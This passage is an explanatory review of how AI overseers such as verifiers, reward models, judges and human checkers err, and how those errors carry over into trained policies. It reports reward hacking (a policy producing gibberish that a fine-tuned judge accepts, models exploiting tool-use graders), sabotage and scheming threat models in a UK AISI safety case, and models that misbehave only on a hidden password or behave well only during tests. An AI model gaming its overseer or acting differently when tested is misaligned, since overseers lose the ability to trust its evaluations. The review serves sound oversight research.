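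*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) used this method to study AI overseers that read an account of how the work was done. Five models judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all of a user's criteria or broke exactly one, in which case the overseer always had a customer review that exposed the problem. The recommendation came with no account, a short summary, a detailed walkthrough, or a detailed walkthrough that also claimed to have double-checked the criterion that a bad recommendation broke. The researchers analysed 4,551 judgements.

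The overseers rejected at least 99% of bad recommendations on average whatever they read, even a confident account, but the longer accounts made them reject more good ones. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the false-alarm rate rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the detailed one. The criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.59, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66.

Qwen3-Next-80B's false-alarm rate rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most elaborate one. The rates of two Claude Opus models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, increases small enough to be chance. About 60% of the stated reasons for wrong rejections were that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Naming the restaurant removed that complaint and lowered Qwen's rate with the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. But Qwen's false alarms still rose as the accounts grew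 longer, often because when no review confirmed that the restaurant met a criterion, it treated the restaurant as failing it.

The evidence that sensitivity (d′) held steady is weaker than the evidence that the criterion moved. Almost no errors were missed, so d′ depends heavily on the statistical correction for rates near 100%, and a test with subtler errors might have shown a loss of sensitivity. The result also covers only one kind of task.

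UK AISI asks whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to judgements that overseers are confident about. This might help with some of these models. On a 100-point scale, Gemma-3-27B's confidence was 15.7 points lower when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation than when it correctly accepted one, while Qwen's was only half a point lower.

### People checking an AI's answers

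Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments in which people knew that a model was right most of the time but not always. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They made a guess, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

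Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading them made no significant difference overall, though in an exploratory analysis it helped when the model was wrong.

The published counts also allow a rough estimate of the two error rates. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, so they failed to correct about 62% of its mistakes. Their overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18% of its right answers, which gives a J of about 0.2. Someone who always trusted the model would have had a higher accuracy, 75%, but a J of 0. The participants' J may be too high, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model argued for the right answer during the conversation.

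The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be right, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

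The lists didn't help. Participants who had them scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. In both groups, online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave of the experiment, when each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who confirmed one of GPT-4's minor claims may have taken that as support for its conclusion.

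Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also scored 73% on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment. The group of ten is too small to show how much of the main participants' misplaced confidence came from reading GPT-4's answer first, and how much came from hard questions and misleading search results.

### Measured error rates

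The rates below come from different tasks and different standards of truth, so small differences between rows mean little. A dash means the source doesn't give a comparable rate.

| Overseer | Task | Year | False positives | False negatives | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 2025 | 0% | 10.4% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Rule-based checker | General science questions | 2025 | – | 53% | Huang and colleagues |
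| Unit tests | MBPP, short Python programs | 2026 | 15.3% | – | Gupta and Joshi |
| AI judge | MATH-500 | 2025 | 33.6% | 16.2% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | Answers with planted errors | 2026 | 2.0% | 39.2% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Weak AI judge with a list of criteria | Medicine | 2026 | 10.3% | 6.8% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Weak AI judge with a list of criteria | Science | 2026 | 19.8% | 4.4% | Gupta and Joshi |
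| Five AI models, no account of the work | Restaurant recommendations | 2026 | 1.4% | 39% | Chen and colleagues |
| People questioning GPT-3.5 | Law, medicine and Lojban | 2025 | about 62% | about 18% | Recchia and colleagues (calculated from their counts) |

The figure for unit tests is probably too high. It counts programs that passed the original tests but failed a larger set, and only about half of such programs turned out to be wrong on inspection.

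Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers in unexpected formats, while AI judges more often err by accepting wrong ones. But Gupta and Joshi found that what an overseer checks and who built it matter more than its type. In one audit, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten but equivalent answers. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. Of the tests that AI models wrote to repair weak test suites, 61.9% rejected the known correct solution.

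These rates also come from ordinary outputs or from errors that researchers planted. When researchers submitted single symbols or stock opening phrases instead, average false-positive rates reached 14.6% for GPT-4o and 80.6% for Llama-3-70B.

### Error rates that change as the policy improves

An overseer's error rate can change during training even if the policy never learns to exploit the overseer, because better policies make different mistakes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers without an answer key. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, was 32% for answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

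Zhou and colleagues think this is because weaker models contradict themselves and make other visible errors, while stronger ones stay consistent with an early mistake, so the solution looks sound. A separate AI judge did find fewer surface errors in the stronger models' solutions.

Suppose the weaker model is right half the time, the stronger one is right 90% of the time, and the overseer accepts 95% of right answers from both. Keeping only accepted answers lowers the weaker model's error rate from 50% to 25%, but lowers the stronger model's only from 10% to 9%. The stronger model's accepted answers are better, but the overseer contributes almost nothing to their quality.

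False negatives depend more on how hard the question is. Gupta and Joshi report that the overseers in this study rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The overseers tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the one they were judging, so when they couldn't solve a problem, they often rejected a correct answer. If developers give a policy harder questions as it improves, both error rates could rise.

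The comparison covers finished models, not stages of one policy's training. There is less direct evidence from training, and most of it concerns overseers without a trusted answer key. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy's own majority answer served as the key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. They regard similar drift in overseers with a trusted key as a hypothesis.

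Training with a more accurate overseer has also sometimes produced a policy that was no better. Huang and colleagues used a small AI judge to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning the judge raised the share of right answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge scored 55.6% on maths tests, compared with 57.3% with the original judge and 55.0% with the rule-based checker alone. The policy had learned to produce single symbols and gibberish that the fine-tuned judge accepted as correct. The test of the judge's accuracy hadn't included such answers.

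Gupta and Joshi mention two similar cases. A checker called xVerify was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark, yet trained better policies. Accuracy is a coarse guide to how well a judge will train a policy, but it still matters. In another study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

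Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training, and testing AI judges with attacks. However, the results of these attacks can't be used to predict what a policy will do. Huang and colleagues' original judge accepted more than 20% of wrong answers under several kinds of attack, but the policy trained with it never exploited these flaws, perhaps because it was too weak to find them.

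### Estimating ε without true judgements

All these measurements rely on someone knowing the right answers. Irving's debate protocol from UK AISI assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of some distribution of questions. Wei Dai asked how anyone could check this by experiment, since many of the questions people would have to answer have no true answers to compare theirs with.

Irving gave two replies. The first was that larger teams, more expertise and more time sometimes make a judgement more accurate. If developers also know the distribution of questions, which he conceded is hard, they can compare ordinary judgements with ones made with these extra resources and learn something about ε.

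Comparing people's judgements with those of a careful expert panel would find errors caused by haste or ignorance, but not errors that the experts share. If people are wrong on 3% of questions and the panel corrects two-thirds of those errors, the comparison gives an ε of 2% instead of 3%. More effort doesn't always help. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in wrong answers after 20 minutes of research, although these participants were not experts. The comparison is most convincing where there is independent evidence that the careful judgements are right, for example when the experts' predictions later come true.

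Irving's second reply was to set ε by what is competitive instead of what is safe. A larger ε lets Bob overwrite more of the judge's answers, which protects against more human error but makes true claims harder to defend. Developers would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing", but expects to need the same approach for many safety settings that reduce capability somewhat.

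That procedure finds the highest error rate developers can guard against while still getting useful work, not the actual error rate. If people are wrong on 3% of questions and useful work stops once ε exceeds 1%, the developer will choose a value just below 1%. The guarantee then won't apply, and nothing in the tuning would reveal the problem.

The two replies are more useful together. If a comparison with expensive expert judgements finds that people err on 2% of questions, and the system can tolerate an ε of only 1%, developers know that the protocol's assumption fails, provided the expert judgements are mostly right. But if the comparison finds an error rate of only 0.5%, the assumption could still be false, because people and experts may be making the same mistakes.

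## Measuring how much of the overseer's error the trained system inherits

A developer has to measure the trained system's failure rate separately, because it can't be worked out from the overseer's error rate alone. How low the failure rate must be depends on how much harm a failure would do. A writing assistant that gives one poor answer in a hundred may be good enough, but a system that can delete a hospital's records has to be far more reliable.

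### Low and high stakes

Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation *low-stakes* if a handful of decisions never matters much. The system's average behaviour matters instead, over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. In a *high-stakes* situation, one or a few errors can do great and perhaps irreversible harm.

His formal version uses three quantities. The most that any single decision can cost is ρ, the delay before retraining takes effect (counted in decisions) is k, and the total number of decisions is T. The goal is to keep the system's total loss, compared with a system that always acts as it should, within a constant multiple of

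ρk√T.

Suppose each decision can cause a loss of at most 1 unit and retraining takes effect 100 decisions later. Ignoring the constant, the limit on total loss over a million decisions is 100,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is a million units, or 0.01 per decision, so the limit per decision shrinks as the system runs longer. But if a single decision can cause a loss of a million units, the limit is too high to be useful.

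The limit comes from the theory of online learning, in which a system keeps training on the decisions it actually faces. When the questions change, the system does badly until it adapts, which does little harm if the stakes are low. Such limits have been proved only under a mathematical condition (convexity) that neural networks don't meet. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly but can't prove it.

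He also assumes a perfect objective, so the limit doesn't account for overseer error. Suppose an overseer always overrates one kind of action, and a policy that learns to take it loses 0.2 units per decision. Retraining reinforces the action, so after 100 million decisions the loss is 20 million units, 20 times the limit in the example. Continued training can help a policy adapt to new questions, but it can't remove failures that the overseer rewards.

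Low stakes don't guarantee a good outcome either. Christiano describes a world in which safeguards make every big change slow, but things still get worse through many small steps that people don't understand.

UK AISI relies on low stakes in its safety case for an AI research agent. The developer estimates how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a piece of research, then shows that the agent is unlikely to take that many in one run. Suppose sabotage takes five bad actions, and an agent with an error rate of 0.1% takes 1,000 actions per run, for an average of one bad action per run. If errors are independent, about 0.4% of runs will contain five or more. If the agent can concentrate its errors in certain runs, up to 20% of runs could contain five, with the same average. UK AISI therefore treats every error as though a competent schemer had chosen it.

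When the stakes are high, a single error may cause serious harm before the system can be retrained. The developer therefore needs evidence of a very low failure rate before anyone uses the system.

### How many trials it takes

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A test with no failures in n trials therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3/n. Supporting a rate below one in a thousand takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and supporting one below one in a million takes 3 million. If one trial fails, the required totals rise to about 4,700 and 4.7 million.

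These figures soon become impractical. Suppose a system will make 10 million high-stakes decisions, and its developer will accept a 1% chance that any of them fails. The failure rate must then be at most one in a billion, and supporting that takes 3 billion trials without a failure, which is 300 times the number of decisions the system will make.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft cause fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

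They ask what an observer with no prior opinion of a program should conclude after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of surviving a million. To give it a 50% chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer would have to test it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

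An observer can start with more confidence in the program, but that confidence needs evidence too. If all ten programs produced by a development method have been reliable enough, and the observer knows nothing else about the method, the chance that the next one will be is 11 in 12, or about 92%. This assumes that the new program resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. Nobody has a good measure of how similar a new AI model is to its predecessors either.

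Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the remaining ones cause failures more rarely. In one command and control system, raising the average time between failures 3.6-fold took nearly 12 times as much testing. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so only a long run without failures afterwards can show that it worked. This is a particular problem for AI systems, because retraining a policy to remove one failure can change its behaviour elsewhere.

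Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surroundings so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. British guidelines for nuclear power told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. In Christiano's terms, these mechanisms lowered the stakes of each software failure.

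### Extrapolating from near misses

A test with no failures can still reveal how close the system came to failing. If a language model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, a single attempt will probably look safe, while repeated attempts will expose the risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values among far more queries:

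1. They estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in the test, either by sampling many responses or by reading the model's own output probabilities.
2. They keep the ten queries with the highest values.
3. They fit a line that relates the rarity of a query to its score, which is −log(−log p).
4. They extend the line to queries too rare to appear in the test.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically produces a harmful answer 0.01% of the time, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so 0.1% of the time. The value of −log p then falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor repeatedly gives 0.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000, 2% in 100,000 and 5% in a million.

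Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, 34% of the method's forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ten.

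A harmful answer that is unlikely on any single query can become likely over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, which fails if attackers learn from their attempts. They also assume that the riskiest test queries already lie on the line that the rarer ones follow. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a particular password, and nothing in the test resembles that password, the ten highest scores won't reveal the problem. The largest simulated deployments were about 1,000 times the size of the test, so forecasting from thousands of queries to billions would extend the line much further than anyone has checked.

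To judge whether a response was harmful, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it. These measures are convenient substitutes for a true judgement, and their errors carry over into the forecast.

### Looking inside the model

The Alignment Research Center hopes to use a model's internal workings to estimate how often rare failures occur. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) started with language models of only one, two and four layers. They tried to estimate how often each model would predict a particular token (a word or part of a word) when given random text of a certain kind. They picked tokens that the models predicted between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true frequencies, but allowed each estimation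 method only 65,536 runs.

One group of methods, *importance sampling*, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and tests those more often. To correct for the extra testing, these methods count each result for less, so an input tested 1,000 times as often as it would normally occur counts as a thousandth of an occurrence each time. They need no assumption about how the model works, but they have to find inputs that trigger the failure.

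The other group, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need to find a trigger. Its main method records the model's activations, the internal numbers the model uses to compute its output, and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many of these would produce the rare output.

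This works if the two parts vary independently. Suppose the output requires both parts to have unusual values, and each does so in one of every 30,000 inputs. The output then appears once in 900 million inputs if the parts are independent, but once in 30,000 if the unusual values always occur together.

Importance sampling and activation extrapolation methods both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was usually more accurate. Wu and Hilton are still interested in activation extrapolation because a developer may not be able to find the inputs that cause a catastrophe.

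Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both importance sampling and activation extrapolation. Importance sampling often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate rare events, because the two parts it treats as independent weren't. The earlier study had also adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

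Their alternative splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. It keeps the sampled activations that come closest to producing the output, makes slightly altered copies of them, keeps the closest of those, and so on. If a tenth of the samples pass each of nine stages, the event has a probability of one in a billion. The altered copies have to remain realistic, so the method relies on a fitted model of which activations normally occur.

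When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method was more accurate than activation extrapolation in two of the three models and about equally accurate in the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. These tests cover only tiny models and single tokens.

In the longer term, ARC aims to avoid assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with the question of what share of numbers below about a billion have an even number of prime factors. If 520 of 1,000 random numbers do, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 52%. ARC's approach starts from an argument that the answer should be about half and changes the estimate only for the 1,000 numbers it has checked, which leaves it at almost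 exactly 50%. The argument could be wrong, but a model that behaves well only during tests can't distort the estimate simply by passing them.

ARC's full plan is to watch a model's structure form during training, use that structure to estimate the model's chance of causing a catastrophe, and train the model to lower the estimate. So far it has a method that beats sampling for simple networks, on average over random weights. ARC doesn't yet know how to describe the structure that training creates, and has only begun to consider realistic inputs.

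The plan also needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which the researcher considers the most neglected part of the work. A faulty definition would cause the same trouble as a faulty overseer, because even an accurate estimate could measure the wrong thing.

### Grading a system with its own overseer

Computers have made long tests much easier to run since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing, and that the main doubt is then whether the program that checks the results is correct. For AI systems, the most convenient checker is often the overseer from training, but it is a poor choice because training may have taught the policy to exploit the overseer's errors.

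The formula for an overseer's average reward also describes its pass rates:

observed pass rate = false-positive rate + J × true pass rate.

The overseer that accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones can make the trained policy look worse than it is. If the overseer passes 80% of the policy's answers, the share of all the policy's answers that are right is (0.80 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 88%. But if training has raised the false-positive rate above 5% and the overseer still rejects 10% of right answers, the true share is below 88%.

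| False-positive rate after training | Youden's J | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.85 | 88% |
| 40% | 0.50 | 80% |
| 60% | 0.30 | 67% |
| 75% | 0.15 | 33% |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0% |

A developer who sees only the 80% can't tell these cases apart, but rechecking some of the accepted answers would help. Fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong in the first row, compared with 10% in the second, so a careful judge who rechecked 100 from each would expect to find about one error in the first and ten in the second.

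The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 answers, an observed pass rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Dividing by J increases this margin to 3 points in the first row and 17 in the fourth, even if the developer knows both error rates exactly.

Correcting the pass rate is impractical for very reliable systems. A perfect policy would pass this overseer 90% of the time, and a policy that fails once in 1,000 answers would pass 89.9% of the time. To detect the difference, a developer would need nearly 500,000 answers and would have to know the overseer's false-negative rate to within a tenth of a percentage point.

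Looking only for failures avoids the second problem if someone rechecks every rejection, but the overseer can still miss some failures. If it misses 40% of them at random, supporting a failure rate below one in a thousand takes 5,000 clean trials instead of 3,000. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal that kind.

The carry-over ratio can hide the deterioration too. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the policy fails on 12% of answers and the overseer errs on 9%. With a rate of 40%, the policy fails on 20% and the overseer errs on 16%. The ratio is about 1.3 in both cases, although both the policy and the overseer are much worse in the second. A report should therefore give the policy's failure rate and the overseer's error rate as well as the ratio.

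### An experiment on the carry-over ratio

To find out how many of a policy's failures come from its overseer, researchers have to control the overseer's errors. The cleanest way is to use a task where a program can supply the true judgement, and then introduce errors on purpose. The starting model, the task and the training method stay the same, while the researchers vary:

- the rate of the errors
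- their structure, which can be random, tied to certain questions, or tied to something the policy can learn to produce
- their direction, meaning false positives or false negatives
- the strength of optimisation, such as the number of training steps or the size of the KL penalty.

Researchers also need two comparison policies. The first is trained on true judgements, to show how often the policy would fail even without the overseer's errors. The second is trained on judgements with random errors, at the same initial rates as the faulty overseer's. Any difference between the second policy and the one trained by the faulty overseer must then come from the structure of the errors.

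The arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues shows why the first comparison matters. With a perfect overseer, Qwen failed on 14.4% of new problems after training. With an overseer that accepted a random half of wrong answers, it failed on 17.8%, so the errors account for about 3.4 points. That overseer would have erred on about 40% of answers from the untrained model, but on only 9% by the end, when there were fewer wrong answers to accept. One training run therefore gives four possible ratios:

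| Overseer's error rate | Ratio for all failures (17.8%) | Ratio for extra failures (3.4 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (39.7%) | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| After training (8.9%) | 2.0 | 0.38 |

The extra failures are the better measure of what the policy inherited, but they are harder to estimate. On 500 test problems, the difference between the two policies has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so it could be due to chance. Detecting an effect of 1 point would take about 10,000 problems and several runs with different random seeds.

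Egashira and colleagues use most of the design, including tracking the true reward throughout. At each training step, they took four answers to each of 64 questions and compared the faulty overseer's verdicts with the true ones. They used each question only once so that the policy couldn't improve its score by memorizing answers. The estimates from individual steps are still rough, because once the policy is right 90% of the time, only about 26 of the 256 answers are wrong, and a false-positive rate estimated from 26 answers can be off by nearly 20 percentage points.

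Richard Möhn's unfinished project would have added a comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning, and a study of overseer failures within the loop of amplification and distillation.

An experiment on the loop would have to record the failure rates of both the amplified system and the system trained on it in each round, so that researchers could tell which step to improve. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time, its amplified version 3%, and the newly trained system 2%. Distillation has removed a third of the amplified system's failures, but the failure rate has still doubled over the round. Three rounds like this would raise it from 1% to 8%.

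According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers have audited the overseers of long AI agent tasks but haven't yet studied how the overseers' errors affect training. In one audit of automatic graders for tool use, 13 frontier models exploited the graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Strengthening the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

A study of training on long tasks would also have to measure the agent's and the overseer's errors in the same unit, such as per step or per task. An agent that fails independently on 1% of steps and cannot recover fails on 63% of 100-step tasks. Dividing a failure rate per task by an overseer's error rate per step would therefore give a large carry-over ratio that doesn't measure inheritance.

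Gupta and Joshi's survey covers automatic rewards and leaves out human overseers. Human overseers are expensive to use in this kind of experiment. Egashira and colleagues' overseer gave 128,000 verdicts in a run of 500 steps. At one minute per verdict, a person would need more than a year of full-time work to give that many.

Researchers could instead train a model to imitate human judgements, as in UK AISI's safety case, but they would then have to measure both how far the human judgements are from the truth and how far the model's judgements are from the human ones. UK AISI suggests testing human accuracy with trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where the answers are known. It warns that the results may not apply to other subjects, and that nobody knows what level of systematic error would be low enough.

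### What researchers should report

Studies rarely describe an overseer in enough detail for others to reproduce its errors. Even work on better overseers leaves out important figures. For example, Gupta and Joshi mention a small model that rechecks rejected answers. Using it raised the trained policy's score by 2.6 to 2.8 points, but its developers didn't report how often it accepted wrong answers. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi proposed a reporting protocol for studies that train language models with automatic overseers.

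| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The overseer's exact version and settings, and separately the program that grades the finished policy | The same training method can get different scores from different graders |
| Both error rates, or J with a margin of error, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training | The rates can change as the policy does |
| Separate tests of false positives and false negatives, and attacks on AI judges | They affect training differently, and ordinary outputs may not reveal exploitable errors |
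| True reward beside training reward, for the best and the final version of the policy, with several random seeds | Training reward can rise while true reward falls |
| Success with one attempt and with several, and results for each problem and category | In one study the models lost 21.6% of problems and learned 0.7%, while average accuracy held steady or rose |
| Results for more than one model family, with random and format-only rewards for comparison, on problems newer than the model | Some models improve even with meaningless rewards |
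| The accuracy of the rewards themselves, when the policy's own majority answer serves as the key | In one run, 37% of the keys were right at first but 92% of the rewards were |
| Checked answer keys, training examples filtered by true judgements, and published verdicts and code | Others can look for errors that the researchers missed |

Even when the key is wrong, most wrong answers don't match it, so the overseer correctly rejects them. This helps explain the surprising result in the seventh row.

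The protocol also advises against using *entropy*, a measure of how varied a policy's outputs are, as a sign that training is going well.

A study that followed the protocol would let readers calculate a carry-over ratio using the overseer's error rate from either the start or the end of training. Measuring only at those two points could still miss a lot, because policies sometimes begin to collapse and then recover, or stop cheating and later start again. Regular measurements would catch more of these changes but would require many more true judgements.
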